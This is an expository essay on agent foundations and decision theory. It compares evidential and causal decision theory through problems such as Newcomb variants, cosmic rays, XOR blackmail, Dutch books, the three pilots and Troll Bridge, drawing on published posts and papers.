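Making the trials predictable could address the trouble caused by unpredictable ones, but *Predictable Exploration*, an earlier forum post by abramdemski, explains why this is difficult. If the trial days follow a simple pattern, the agent's own market can predict them too, and the dominant trader regains its influence.

His solution is to have the agent decide on day n using the market's prices from an earlier day, m = f(n), where f is a slowly growing function such as the logarithm. The day-m market can't predict the trials, so it has to learn from their results. A predictor that has run for longer can compute the day-m prices and determine whether a trial is due.

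In Garrabrant's version of Newcomb's problem, suppose that the payoff still depends on the day-n price but the agent chooses by the day-m prices. The day-n price already reflects a trial of the 10, so the trial yields about 0.010, while taking the 5 yields about 0.105. The agent learns to take the 5, and with trials on 1% of days, its average payoff is 0.104.

This makes the agent less intelligent. If f is the logarithm to base 2, the agent decides on day 1,000,000 with the beliefs of day 20, when a logical inductor may still believe almost anything. Even when the day-m prices are sensible, they leave out whatever the agent has worked out since. Suppose a prize is behind one of two doors, and the day-n market can compute which one but the day-m market can't. An agent that uses only the day-m prices will open the wrong door half the time, even though the answer is available to it.

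An agent also learns the wrong thing from trials of single actions in games. A player who cooperates predictably in the prisoner's dilemma invites the other to defect, so the agent would again learn to defect. In matching pennies, where one player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ, any predictable action loses. A commenter on *Predictable Exploration* described exploration as cutting every link it can between an agent and the computations that predict it. This helps the agent against an opponent in matching pennies, but hurts it with a partner who would cooperate if they could foresee its cooperation.

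### Choosing a policy early and an action late

To avoid these losses, abramdemski has the early market choose a policy, which here is a program that takes the later market's prices and outputs an action. Let 𝒫_n be the set of policies under consideration on day n. The agent picks

best_n = the policy p in 𝒫_n with the highest E_m(U(x) | f(x) = m and policy(x) = p)

and then feeds the day-n prices to that policy. On trial days it draws a policy at random instead, and as before only a market that has run for longer than m days can foresee the trial. The formula refers to an unspecified day x because the number n may be so long that the day-m market hasn't started trading sentences about it. The market can still estimate how a policy does on a day of that kind.

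In the two-door problem, the policy "open the door that the day-n market favours" finds the prize, so the agent benefits from its later calculations. In Agent Simulates Predictor, the best policy is to take one box, because the predictor fills the box according to the policy selected by the early market. It has time to work out that policy if f(n) is small enough compared with g(n). But if the predictor fills the box whenever one-boxing is at least 95% likely, one-boxing with a probability just above 95% earns about $50 more on average than always one-boxing. If it instead adds money in proportion to the probability, always one-boxing is best.

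In the prisoner's dilemma, abramdemski suggests a policy he calls NicerBot, which cooperates with a probability slightly higher than its estimate of the other player's probability of cooperating. With the payoffs above and a margin of one percentage point, an opponent who always defects against NicerBot gets 1.04 on average, and one who always cooperates gets 3. So an opponent who can see that the agent is trying NicerBot has a reason to cooperate. The trial then goes well, and the agent learns to use NicerBot outside forced trials too. When two NicerBots play each other, their probabilities of cooperating rise to 1.

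abramdemski admits that this account has gaps. An opponent that cooperates 99% of the time gets 3.02 from NicerBot, slightly more than one that always cooperates, so two NicerBots are not quite in equilibrium. An opponent that follows the naive rule and explores in the ordinary way will defect, because it treats NicerBot's estimate of it as fixed. A shrewder opponent might defect against NicerBot on purpose and hold out for a more generous policy. Because the agent learns from the outcomes of its trials, anyone who can predict the trials can decide what it learns.

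The set of policies also has to grow slowly. It must grow to eventually include the best policy, but the policy with the highest of many rough estimates tends to be overestimated. Traders can correct this by betting against all the policies whose estimates are near the top, if they have time to identify them.

The choice of f is more troublesome. If f grows too slowly, the agent chooses its policy using an immature market. If it grows too fast, the market's prices already reflect the predictor's forecast when the agent chooses, and the agent takes both boxes again. In *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, abramdemski calls the method a "dirty trick" because it settles what happens in the long run for a well-chosen f but gives no way to choose one. He has suggested adding stages, so that the agent uses one market to decide how it will use a later one to choose a policy. Martín Soto objected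 in a comment that the agent must still trade off learning too little against learning too much, and that nobody can say in general which facts it should wait for.

Agents that search for proofs may not have this way out. In another comment on *Predictable Exploration*, the predictor in Newcomb's problem looks for a proof of one-boxing using Peano arithmetic plus the axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent. An agent that thinks only briefly can see that if it one-boxes, there will be a short proof for the predictor to find, so it one-boxes and gets the million. But an agent that wants to think longer in other problems has to recognise when to stop, which must be early enough for the predictor to prove what it does and late enough for the agent to have verified that the predictor makes no false predictions. A version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length makes it very unlikely that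 any moment satisfies both conditions. Such a moment probably does exist for a logical inductor, which can come to trust a predictor without proving it sound.

### Hiding one fact from a well-informed market

An agent that decides from an early market avoids knowing its own action in advance, but it also gives up a great deal of other knowledge. Nisan tried to keep that other knowledge in *Logical counterfactuals and differential privacy* (2018). Differential privacy is a method of publishing statistics about a group without revealing much about any member. Nisan's agent summarises what the later market knows in a variable that, according to the early market, carries no information about the agent's own action. It then estimates the value of each action given that summary. In a variant of Agent Simulates Predictor where two-boxing sometimes earns a bonus, the agent would know whether the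 bonus was on offer while still regarding its own choice as open. Nisan later added that the article has major flaws. The construction maximises how much the summary reveals to somebody who already knows the action, but the theorem and examples need it to maximise how much the summary reveals to somebody who doesn't. The proposal also depends far more than the article suggested on which facts the designer feeds into the summary.

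### The case for taking both boxes

Not everyone agrees that two-boxing in these problems is a mistake. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz holds that when both boxes in Newcomb's problem are transparent, the rational choice is to take both, because the agent is then sure to get $1,000 more. He holds this even though most people who take both leave with $1,000 and almost all who take one leave with a million. An agent that can read its own price or compute its predictor's forecast can likewise tell what the box contains. When the price of "the agent takes the 5" is 0.01, Garrabrant's agent is choosing between 0.011 and 0.006, and its choice of 0.011 is hard to fault.

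Elsewhere, Schwarz calls it uncontroversial that someone who can commit to one-boxing before the prediction should do so. But he means a commitment that turns the later self into an automaton, which carries out the plan without deciding anything. A defender of two-boxing can regard abramdemski's early market as making this kind of commitment. The commitment would be wise, but its success wouldn't show what an agent that is still free to choose should do once it knows what the box contains.

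A commenter on *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* gives a different reason. The agent cannot prove that the predictor's axioms are consistent, so it arguably has no grounds to trust the forecast and is right to take both boxes. The commenter still worries that the agent proves that one-boxing yields nothing without also proving that it yields a million. Proving both or neither would have been less misleading.

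People also dispute whether the test is fair. The discussion *Is Agent Simulates Predictor a fair problem* begins with the worry that the predictor can only forecast agents whose algorithms are simple enough, so the payoff depends on how an agent reasons and not just on what it does. No algorithm can do well on every decision problem, because some problems penalize every agent that doesn't reason in one arbitrarily chosen way. One reply imagines a long series of Agent Simulates Predictor problems with a logical inductor as the predictor. The inductor learns how the agent behaves, whatever its source code, so in the long run only the agent's policy matters.

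But in a long series, a defender of CDT has another answer. If today's action affects how the market prices tomorrow's, an agent that cares about its total income has an ordinary causal reason to take the 5. It gives up 0.005 today to keep receiving a reward of nearly 0.1 on later days. Garrabrant's agent lacks that reason only because each of its days has a separate utility. This answer doesn't cover the last day of a series, or a single meeting with a predictor that has studied the agent's program. A reliable one-boxer still ends up richer in those cases, and a defender of two-boxing has to say, as Schwarz does of the transparent boxes, that the million goes to people who choose irrationally.

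## Actions treated as evidence of a fault in the agent

An action can be evidence about the agent's own condition, just as it is evidence about a forecast in Newcomb's problem. If an agent almost never takes some action, a fault may be the cause on most of the occasions when it does. An estimate conditional on that action then describes a faulty agent.

The commenter Diffractor used the cosmic ray problem to raise this difficulty in reply to *Dutch-Booking CDT*, a post by Abram Demski (abramdemski in earlier sections). An agent chooses between two paths. The left path is worth 0 and the right path is worth −10, so it should go left. Very rarely, a cosmic ray hits its circuits and it loses 1,000. We assume a strike always sends the agent right. Demski suggested a probability of one in a million for a strike and one in a billion for an exploratory trial of the right path.

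With these numbers, the agent goes right because of a strike about 1,000 times for every time it goes right as a trial. The probability of a strike, given that it goes right, is 1,000/1,001, or 99.9%, and the expected utility of going right is −10 − 0.999 × 1,000, or about −1,009. If the agent instead explores once in a thousand choices, trials outnumber strikes by a thousand to one. The probability of a strike given "right" falls to 0.1%, and the expected utility is about −11. Changing how often the agent explores therefore changes its estimate for the same path by almost 1,000.

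### A belief that keeps itself true

The bad estimate is harmless in Diffractor's problem because going left is better anyway. In an invented variant, going right is worth +10, and strikes and trials are as rare as before. A healthy agent should go right in this variant, so the bad estimate does harm.

| What the agent usually does | Probability of a strike, given "right" | Value of right | Value of left | What the agent chooses |
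|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goes left | 99.9% | −989 | 0 | Left |
| Goes right | 0.0001% | 9.999 | 0 | Right |

Whichever way the agent usually goes, its habit produces the estimates that justify it. An agent that usually goes left believes "I go right only when I am damaged". That belief is almost exactly true, and it stays true because the agent acts on it. Over a million choices, the agent gives up about 10 million units of utility. It can expect one strike in that time, which reduces its utility by 1,000 and would have happened anyway.

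Both checks from the 5-and-10 problem miss this fault, which does not depend on a dominant trader. Contracts on the right path do settle, and on average they pay what the market predicted. Redistributing the traders' starting wealth would not change the estimate. To find the fault, an observer would have to sort the settled contracts by cause. Those that settled after a strike paid −990, while the few that settled after a trial paid +10. To correct the estimate by exploring, the agent would have to make trials more than 99 times as common as strikes, which would mean a trial in about one choice in 10,000.

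Yudkowsky and Soares give a similar example in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017). Their EDT agent, Eve, can take $1 or $100, but a ray very occasionally makes her do the opposite of what she would have done. If she learns that the ray has struck her, she needs a $1,000 hospital check-up. If Eve almost always takes the $1, she finds that she takes the $100 only when the ray has struck, at a net loss of $900, so she keeps taking the $1. A CDT agent who heard the same statistic about itself would take the $100 anyway, making the statistic false. In Soares and Fallenstein's version, an agent considering the best action would even pay a significant sum to be reset, because it would assume that a ray had compromised it.

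One commenter on Demski's post argued that if an agent is confident it will go left and then goes right, the fault is in its model of the world, not in EDT. This argument doesn't apply to the variant, where the agent goes left as it predicted. The commenter also conceded that EDT makes the modelling harder, because the model has to predict a choice that depends on the model.

Another defence is to separate what the agent's calculation recommends from what its body does. When a ray jerks the steering to the right, the calculation hasn't recommended going right, so an agent that conditions on "my calculation recommends right" gets an estimate of about 10. This works only if rays bypass the calculation. If a ray can also corrupt the calculation, a recommendation to go right is again a sign of damage.

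Schwarz's *A dutch book against CDT?* discusses a more general view, held by some philosophers, that an agent should not treat its actions as evidence about the past while it is deliberating. Any strike would already have happened, so on this view going right is no evidence about whether one occurred. However, an EDT agent that reasoned this way would also take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

### Conditional estimates that exist but mislead

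Jessica Taylor's *EDT solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles* starts from an agent that is certain to take the 5, so its estimate for the 10 is conditional on an event with probability zero and can be anything. Taylor noticed that this failure is extremely unstable. As soon as the agent gives any positive probability to taking the 10, its estimate for the 10 is perfect. She therefore defines an EDT agent that consults a conditional oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions of the form "given F, is the probability of E above or below p?", including questions about agents that use the device. It works as follows:

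1. The oracle's answers may be random, so there is a probability distribution over complete sets of answers. The distribution is "fully mixed" if every possible set has positive probability.
2. Under a fully mixed distribution, the agent takes each action with positive probability, so every estimate conditional on an action is defined.
3. The agent's actual oracle need not be fully mixed. But its answers must be a limit of the accurate answers for a sequence of fully mixed distributions that come closer and closer to it.
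4. In the 5-and-10 problem, the accurate answer at every step of such a sequence is that the 10 is better. The limit therefore gives the same answer, and the agent takes the 10.

A fixed-point theorem shows that such an oracle exists. Taylor compares the idea to trembling-hand equilibrium in game theory, which keeps only strategies that still make sense if players occasionally make mistakes. The agent never has to try the worse action, because it relies on imagined agents that try it less and less often.

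But a limit of estimates can be well defined and still mislead. Suppose we apply the same construction to the variant of the cosmic ray problem, starting from an agent that usually goes left. The imagined mistakes become rarer, while cosmic rays still strike once in a million choices.

| Chance of an imagined mistake | Value of the 10 in the 5-and-10 problem | Value of right in the ray problem |
|---|---|---|
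| One in a thousand | 1 | 9 |
| One in a million | 1 | −490 |
| One in a billion | 1 | −989 |
| In the limit | 1 | −990 |

In the 5-and-10 problem, the agent gets the same payoff whichever kind of accident leads it to take the 10. In the ray problem, the payoff depends on the kind of accident, and in the limit only ray strikes remain. The oracle correctly reports −990 for going right, so the agent goes left. Even without the oracle, the agent's estimate for going right was defined, because strikes alone give "right" a positive probability.

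Taylor's method also has trouble with sequences of decisions. She splits an agent with three actions into two agents, where the first can pass control to the second, and shows that they choose the best action when the payoffs are 5, 10 and 15. According to a later edit to her post, splitting an agent this way sometimes fails. She also leaves open whether the method can be combined with logical inductors.

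### Paying for good news

The chicken rule keeps an agent unsure of what it will do, and this uncertainty can make an EDT agent do worse when someone else can predict its action.

Suppose an agent has invested in a company and thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a hidden scandal that would cost the agent $150 million. A researcher who can read the agent's source code finds out whether there is a scandal and predicts whether the agent would pay $1 million on request. The researcher asks for the money if there is a scandal or the agent would pay, but not both. Philosophers call this scheme XOR blackmail, after the logical operation "exclusive or". The agent knows all this and trusts the researcher's predictions.

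When the request arrives, the EDT agent reasons that if it pays, there is no scandal and it loses only $1 million, and that if it refuses, there must be a scandal and it loses $150 million. So it pays, even though paying doesn't affect whether there is a scandal.

| | Scandal (0.4%) | No scandal (99.6%) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent that would pay | No request, loses $150 million | Request, pays $1 million | $1.596 million |
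| An agent that would refuse | Request, loses $150 million | No request, loses nothing | $0.6 million |

The usual defence of EDT here is the "tickle defence". The agent knows its own program, so it should be able to work out what it will do before it acts. If it knows that it is the kind of agent that pays, then it knows what the researcher predicted, and considering a refusal gives it no further evidence about the scandal. It would then keep its money, which contradicts the assumption that it pays, so the original argument for paying must contain a mistake.

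The chicken rule blocks this defence, because an agent that follows it cannot prove that it will pay. The agent knows that the researcher has predicted it correctly, so its action remains evidence about the prediction, and therefore about the scandal. As a result, it pays. If the agent learned of the scheme early enough, it would route the researcher's messages to its spam folder.

This weakness would be hard to remove without also losing an EDT agent's ability to take one box in Newcomb's problem, which depends on the same uncertainty.

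### An agent that doesn't know its own preferences

The best-known argument against EDT is the smoking lesion, in which smoking is harmless but a lesion causes both cancer and a liking for cigarettes. An EDT agent that would enjoy smoking abstains, because smoking would be evidence of the lesion. The tickle defence applies again, because an agent that feels the urge to smoke already has that evidence. The story is also hard to make consistent, since if everyone follows EDT and abstains, smoking is no longer correlated with the lesion.

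Demski repaired the example with robots that cannot inspect their own preferences. The part of a robot that makes decisions uses its utility function, but the part that holds its beliefs has no access to that function. Half the robots gain 10 from smoking and the other half lose 1, the price of the cigarettes. A hunter with a list of serial numbers destroys every smoke-loving robot, whether or not it smokes. All robots value being destroyed at −100.

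Suppose every robot follows EDT and takes each action at least 1% of the time. The robots that dislike smoking smoke 1% of the time. The smoke-lovers would stop if they smoked freely, because smoking would then be near-certain evidence of being on the hunter's list, but they would start again if they smoked as rarely as the others, because it would then be no evidence. They settle at smoking about 1.5% of the time. At that rate, smoking raises the probability of being on the list by 10 percentage points, and the expected loss of 10 cancels the pleasure. They give up nearly all the pleasure of smoking, and the hunter destroys them anyway. A CDT robot would smoke, because smoking doesn't put it on the list.

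Demski calls this a bad way to design an agent, though not an unrealistic one. A commenter answered with a case that seems to count against CDT instead. The robots no longer mind being destroyed, and for a smoke-lover, smoking is worth 10 if the hunter will destroy it but −90 if it survives and falls ill. The hunter destroys all the smoke-lovers and no other robots, so a smoke-lover would gain 10 by smoking. A smoke-loving EDT robot reasons that only smoke-lovers would smoke, so it smokes and gets 10. A CDT robot that thinks it equally likely to be of either type calculates an average of −40 and doesn't smoke.

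Diffractor defended the CDT robot by retelling the case with a magic sword that helps good people and torments evil ones. In a country where most people are evil, someone who can't tell which they are has good reason to leave the sword alone. Diffractor's diagnosis of both cases is that the robot calculates with a smoke-lover's utilities while its probabilities allow for being the other type, which seems right to me. That makes the smoking lesion weaker evidence against EDT than the cosmic ray problem, where the agent knows its preferences.

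### Using causal estimates instead

CDT handles all these examples by ignoring what an action reveals about its causes. *EDT and the Ostrich*, a paper by Isaacs and Levinstein, sets the two rules side by side. Let K range over the possible states of everything upstream of the action A. Then

EDT: value of A = sum over K of Pr(K | A) × (expected utility of A in K)

CDT: value of A = sum over K of Pr(K) × (expected utility of A in K)

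In the variant of the ray problem, K is either "strike" or "no strike". A CDT agent assigns a strike the same one-in-a-million probability whether it goes left or right, so it values going right at 9.999 and going left at −0.001, and it goes right. Once it does so regularly, its conditional estimate for going right is also 9.999.

CDT therefore always has a defined estimate, but Taylor points out that it can be strange. If a deterministic agent always takes the 10, the counterfactual in which it takes the 5 breaks a physical law, and breaking that law could have important consequences besides the action.

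In *Dutch-Booking CDT*, Demski argues that an agent whose causal estimates differ from its conditional ones is open to a Dutch book, a set of bets that it accepts one by one although together they lose money whatever happens. His example is Death in Damascus, in which Death predicts whether the agent will stay in the city or run, waits in the predicted place, and always finds the agent. A CDT agent that stays or runs with equal probability still thinks each choice gives it a 50% chance of survival, because it treats Death's location as fixed.

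As part of the same choice, a bookie offers a side bet that costs 1 and pays 3 if the agent survives. By the causal estimate, the bet is worth 0.5 × 3 − 1 = 0.5, so the agent buys it. Then, before the agent sees the result, the bookie offers it 0.5 for a promise to pay 3 if it survives. The agent now treats its action as a fact like any other, concludes that it will not survive, and takes the 0.5, expecting never to pay the 3.

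| | Agent dies | Agent survives |
|---|---|---|
| First bet | −1 | +2 |
| Second bet | +0.5 | −2.5 |
| Total | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The agent can foresee the second bet and still buy the first, because refusing the first wouldn't stop the bookie from offering the second.

Demski concluded that causal and conditional estimates should be equal for every action with a nonzero probability. The condition matters because the bookie's profit shrinks with the action's probability. Diffractor raised the cosmic ray problem to show that the argument doesn't cover every case. To exploit the gap between −10 and −1,010, the bookie might offer a bet generous enough to make the agent go right. But going right would then be sensible and no longer a sign of a strike, so the gap would close.

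Demski replied with bets too small to change the choice. Before deciding, the agent can pay a millionth of a unit for a promise of 2 units if a ray strikes and it goes right. That has a probability of one in a million, so the promise is worth two millionths. During the decision, the bookie offers a tenth of a millionth to cancel the promise. An agent that is about to choose left sees no chance of going right, so it accepts and has a net loss of nine tenths of a millionth. The loss depends on how the agent represents its choice. If it understands that a ray can still send it right after it has chosen left, the promise is still worth two millionths to it, and it won't cancel for a tenth of a millionth.

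### The revised bet and its loopholes

In *When is CDT Dutch bookable*, Demski asked for a precise statement of the argument's assumptions, and he later gave a more general version. Suppose an agent takes action a with probability 10%. Its causal estimate of the action's utility U is 10, and its conditional estimate is 4.

1. Before the decision, the bookie sells the agent a certificate that pays 10 − U if the agent takes a, and nothing otherwise. The agent bets by its ordinary probabilities here, so it values the certificate at 0.1 × (10 − 4), or 0.6. It pays 0.4.
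2. During the decision, the bookie offers to buy the certificate back for 0.2.
3. If the agent is considering a, it now uses its causal estimate and expects U to be 10. The certificate looks worthless, so selling it is better than keeping it.
4. If the agent is considering any other action, the certificate will pay nothing, so again selling is better.

The agent loses 0.2 whichever action it takes. The bookie needs no information that the agent lacks, since the agent knows both estimates and the probability of the action. The agent also cannot justify the sale by saying that it learned something between the two offers. It sells whatever it decides, so it could have foreseen the sale and declined to buy.

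A critic answered that the result depends on where the 10% comes from. Suppose the agent would always choose something else, and takes a only when an exploration step forces it to. It then sells the certificate when its own choice goes through, but still holds the certificate when it is forced to take a, and the certificate then pays 6 on average, so the agent has no sure loss. Demski accepted this, but replied that CDT is supposed to advise all kinds of agents, and that it still recommends a losing pair of bets to this one.

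An agent that knows exactly what it will do also escapes the argument. The argument then covers only the action the agent takes, and a defender of CDT can agree with EDT about that action. In Newcomb's problem, for instance, the two theories agree about what taking both boxes yields and disagree about taking one, which a CDT agent never does. Demski thinks realistic agents seldom have such certainty, since a logical inductor doesn't usually know in advance which of its estimates will be highest. Another commenter suggested that a CDT agent might treat the fact that it is about to act as new evidence and reconsider. If it kept doing this forever, it would never decide and so never lose the bet.

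The equality also doesn't determine which action an agent should choose. In the variant of the ray problem, an agent that usually goes left has a conditional estimate of −989 for going right and a causal estimate of 9.999. It could make the two equal by going right regularly, which would raise the conditional estimate, or by adopting −989 as its causal estimate and continuing to go left. Demski presents the argument as a constraint on counterfactuals rather than a case for EDT, partly because he thinks EDT does worse on Troll Bridge.

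### Paying to avoid one's own choice

The loss in Demski's bets can be tiny if the agent rarely takes the action. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a case where a CDT agent loses money through an action it readily chooses. A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may take one or neither. The day before, the seller put $3 in each box she predicted the buyer would not take. Her predictions are right 75% of the time.

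Any box the buyer chooses has a 25% chance of containing the $3, so buying loses 25 cents on average. An EDT buyer therefore walks away. A CDT buyer treats the contents as fixed. At least one box must be full, so the buyer's probabilities for the two boxes add up to at least 1. One of the boxes therefore has at least a 50% chance of being full and seems to be worth at least $1.50. The buyer pays $1 for it and expects to regret the purchase immediately.

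Oesterheld and Conitzer turn this into a certain loss by adding an earlier choice. On Monday, after the prediction, the seller offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for 20 cents. The buyer knows that on Tuesday it will buy a box and lose 25 cents on average, so it pays the 20 cents. It would have lost nothing by refusing both offers.

The seller can still profit from a CDT buyer who tries to be unpredictable, because she needs to predict the buyer's choice only slightly better than chance if she adjusts the prize. If the buyer is a deterministic program and she has its source code, she can predict it perfectly. Tossing a coin doesn't necessarily help, because the seller can arrange to empty both boxes if she sees the buyer toss one, and the buyer then prefers not to randomise.

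Another possible defence is that EDT's advice can change over time too. Before seeing into two transparent Newcomb boxes, an EDT agent would pay to commit itself to taking only one, but once it sees what they contain, it takes both. Oesterheld and Conitzer answer that seeing the boxes explains the change. Nothing comparable happens between Monday and Tuesday. The CDT agent just treats its present choice differently from its future one.

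Oesterheld and Conitzer also consider ways to modify CDT. One is to require that an option still look best once the agent knows it will choose it, but none of the three options meets this requirement. Choosing a whole plan on Monday avoids the 20-cent fee but not the loss in the single sale. A more promising change is to let the buyer hold several probability distributions at once and judge each option by the distribution under which it does worst. Each box is then probably empty under at least one distribution, so the buyer buys neither. The same agent would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Oesterheld and Conitzer regard the case as devastating for orthodox CDT, but someone who defends taking both boxes could adopt this last change.

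EDT agents are also vulnerable to Dutch books. Conitzer (2015), in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*, constructs one from a puzzle in which a coin toss determines how many times someone is woken, with no memory of earlier awakenings. A Dutch book already existed against CDT agents who, on waking, give heads a probability of one half, and *A Dutch book for CDT thirders* (2020) adds one against those who give it one third. According to the paper, CDT lets the value of outcomes the agent knows to be impossible influence its decision.

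### The three pilots

Reasoning about malfunctions can also mislead a CDT agent that is certain it is working properly. Schwarz's *The three pilots problem for CDT* gives an example in which you are one of three pilots on a ship bound for Betelgeuse. The ship diverts to a service station only if at least two pilots vote for it. Occasionally a cosmic ray hits a pilot and makes them vote at random. If that has happened, it is best to divert for medical treatment, and otherwise it is best to continue. The pilots have the same goals and information, and you know that no ray has hit you.

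Your vote matters only if the other two pilots disagree. Two healthy pilots with the same goals and information would presumably vote the same way, so a disagreement means that a ray has hit one of them. Diverting is therefore best in the only case where your vote matters. If all three pilots follow CDT, it seems they should each vote to divert. The ship then stops at the station on almost every voyage with three healthy pilots aboard. EDT pilots reach Betelgeuse because each can treat a vote to continue as evidence that the others will vote the same way.

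Schwarz sees a loophole, since healthy pilots might disagree if each chose partly at random. If continuing is worth 10 when everyone is healthy, diverting is worth 1 when someone is not, and the strike probability is 1%, he finds one equilibrium in which healthy pilots always divert and two in which they randomise. In the better of those two, each healthy pilot votes to continue with probability 0.9995. Healthy pilots then disagree just often enough to balance the cases in which a ray has hit someone.

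The loophole works only if the pilots can count on one another to choose that equilibrium. If rationality permits any of the three equilibria, a pilot who is unsure which one the others will choose will almost never find the two votes exactly equal in value, so has no reason to randomise. The pilot knows that the others are in the same position, so expects healthy colleagues to agree and votes to divert. Schwarz is inclined to add a requirement that rational agents choose the best equilibrium, which goes beyond what CDT requires of a single choice.

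## Refusing a safe action because of a proof about oneself: Troll Bridge

In a problem called Troll Bridge, an agent refuses a safe action because of an inconsistency in its own logic that almost certainly doesn't exist. An agent that avoids a path because of cosmic rays is at least allowing for a fault that occasionally occurs. Sam Eisenstat discovered the Troll Bridge result, and Abram Demski explained it in a 2019 forum post, *Troll Bridge*.

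The agent wants to cross a river. Crossing by the bridge is worth 10, and not crossing the bridge, which means taking a worse route through the stream, is worth 0. But if the agent crosses the bridge for a bad reason, a troll blows it up with the agent on it, which is worth −10. In the first version, the troll blows up the bridge exactly when the agent crosses and Peano arithmetic, the theory in which the agent looks for proofs, is inconsistent. An inconsistent theory proves every statement, so a proof in it would be no reason to cross.

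Hardly any mathematician doubts that Peano arithmetic is consistent, so an agent that simply walked across would get the 10.

### The proof against crossing

The agent uses the method that solved the 5-and-10 problem for Slepnev's agent. It looks first for a proof that crossing yields 10, then for a proof that not crossing yields 10, and then repeats both searches with 0 in place of 10. It takes the action named in the first proof it finds. Let S be the sentence "if the agent crosses, it gets −10".

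1. Suppose that Peano arithmetic proves S and that the agent crosses.
2. The agent crosses only if it has found a proof that crossing yields 10 or that crossing yields 0. Either payoff conflicts with the −10 in S, so Peano arithmetic proves that the agent doesn't cross.
3. Having refuted "the agent crosses", Peano arithmetic also proves "if the agent crosses, it gets 10". The agent looks for this proof first and acts on it. Peano arithmetic can check that, so it proves that the agent crosses.
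4. Peano arithmetic now proves both that the agent crosses and that it doesn't, so it is inconsistent. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10.
5. So if S is provable, then S is true. Peano arithmetic can carry out steps 1 to 4 itself, which means that it proves □S → S.
6. By Löb's theorem, Peano arithmetic proves S.
7. Unless Peano arithmetic is inconsistent, the agent finds no proof of a better payoff for crossing. It does find a proof that not crossing yields 0, so it doesn't cross.

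Demski's version applies Löb's theorem while still assuming that the agent crosses. A commenter, Stuart, pointed out that this isn't valid in general. If the assumption were □B → B, applying the theorem under it would give B, because the assumption trivially implies itself. Peano arithmetic would then prove "(□B → B) → B" for every B, which it can't do if it is sound. The derivation above avoids this error by applying the theorem to the whole conditional S, with no assumption left open.

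Like a spurious proof, the proof of S has a true conclusion only because the agent doesn't take the action. In the 5-and-10 problem, though, the agent looked for the best payoff first, so it found and acted on a proof that taking the 10 yields 10. That search order doesn't help here, because the true payoff of crossing depends on the consistency of Peano arithmetic, which Peano arithmetic can't prove.

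### The result before it had a troll

Eisenstat's own account of the example, in *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*, presents it without a bridge or a troll. It simplifies his earlier counterexample to Garrabrant's conjecture that the lengths of proofs could identify the right counterfactuals. The conjecture is roughly that if an action provably leads to some outcome, and any proof that it doesn't, if there is one, is much longer, then that outcome is what would happen if the agent took the action.

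In Eisenstat's example, a safe action yields 5. A risky one yields 10 if Peano arithmetic is consistent and 0 if it isn't. The agent takes the risky action only if it finds a proof that this yields 10. Eisenstat uses Gödel's theorem to show that it finds none:

1. Add to Peano arithmetic the assumption that the agent takes the risky action and doesn't get 0.
2. Since the agent doesn't get 0, Peano arithmetic is consistent. Since it takes the risky action, it must have found its proof that the action yields 10.
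3. Peano arithmetic can check that the search succeeded, so it proves that the agent takes the risky action and gets 10. Being consistent, it doesn't prove that the action yields 0.
4. The added assumption is therefore consistent with Peano arithmetic. The enlarged theory has just proved its own consistency, which only an inconsistent theory can do.
5. So Peano arithmetic refutes the assumption, which means it proves that the risky action yields 0.

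The agent has no proof that the risky action yields anything else, so by Garrabrant's conjecture, arithmetic would be inconsistent if the agent took it. Eisenstat thinks this is plainly the wrong counterfactual. *Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* proposed a revised conjecture based on a measure of distance between sentences, and Eisenstat found a counterexample to that one too.

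He says the mistake is in step 2. The successful search would cause the action, but the proof assumes the action and infers that the search succeeded. This is valid logic, but Eisenstat calls it "causally backwards". In a causal model, you find out what an action would do by cutting the links between the action and its causes, then following only its effects. Eisenstat says logic lacks a good equivalent of this.

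### An agent that can weigh the risk

An agent that acts only on proofs has an excuse for not crossing, since it can't prove that the bridge is safe. Demski doesn't object to its choice. He objects to its certainty that the bridge would explode, when it ought to be unsure. To show that the same reasoning can produce a bad choice, he gives the agent probabilities. They respect logic, so anything provable has probability 1 and anything refutable has probability 0. The agent stops at the first step that applies:

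1. If P(cross) = 0, cross.
2. If P(not cross) = 0, don't cross.
3. Otherwise take the action with the higher conditional expected utility, and don't cross if they are equal.

The first two steps are a version of the chicken rule. Demski counts step 1 as a bad reason to cross, so the troll now blows up the bridge if the agent crosses because of it.

Suppose again that S is provable and that the agent crosses. The agent is certain of S, so its estimate for crossing, if defined, is −10, which is worse than the 0 for not crossing. Step 1, not step 3, must therefore have made it cross, which means the troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets −10. So if S is provable, it is true, and by Löb's theorem S is provable. The agent values crossing at −10 and doesn't cross.

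The size of the loss doesn't matter. If an explosion costs only 0.000001, the estimate for crossing becomes −0.000001, which is still below 0, and the rest of the proof is unchanged. An agent that weighed the risk would behave very differently:

| Payoff of an explosion | Weighing the risk, cross if the chance of an explosion is below | Agent that finds the proof |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | 50% | Doesn't cross |
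| −0.01 | 99.9% | Doesn't cross |
| −0.000001 | 99.99999% | Doesn't cross |

On the last line, crossing is worthwhile even if the bridge has only a one-in-a-million chance of holding. The agent never makes this calculation, because it is certain that crossing leads to the explosion, so how much it doubts its own logic doesn't affect its decision.

The cosmic ray problem had two stable habits, since an agent that usually went right had accurate estimates that favoured going right. In Troll Bridge, the only stable habit is not crossing, because an agent that usually crossed could still prove S and would stop crossing once it found the proof. Demski calls the problem "the real smoking lesion" because here too an agent avoids an action that would be evidence of something wrong inside it.

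### From the chicken rule to random trials

It seems that the agent could simply try the bridge and see that it holds. Epsilon-exploration would make it do so. But Demski argues that a forced trial is a bad reason for crossing in the same sense as the chicken rule, and he connects the two in four steps:

| Rule | When the agent takes the action |
|---|---|
| Chicken rule with proofs | It has proved that it won't |
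| Chicken rule with probabilities | The action has probability 0 |
| Epsilon version of the chicken rule | The action has a probability below ε |
| Epsilon-exploration | A random device selects it, with probability ε |

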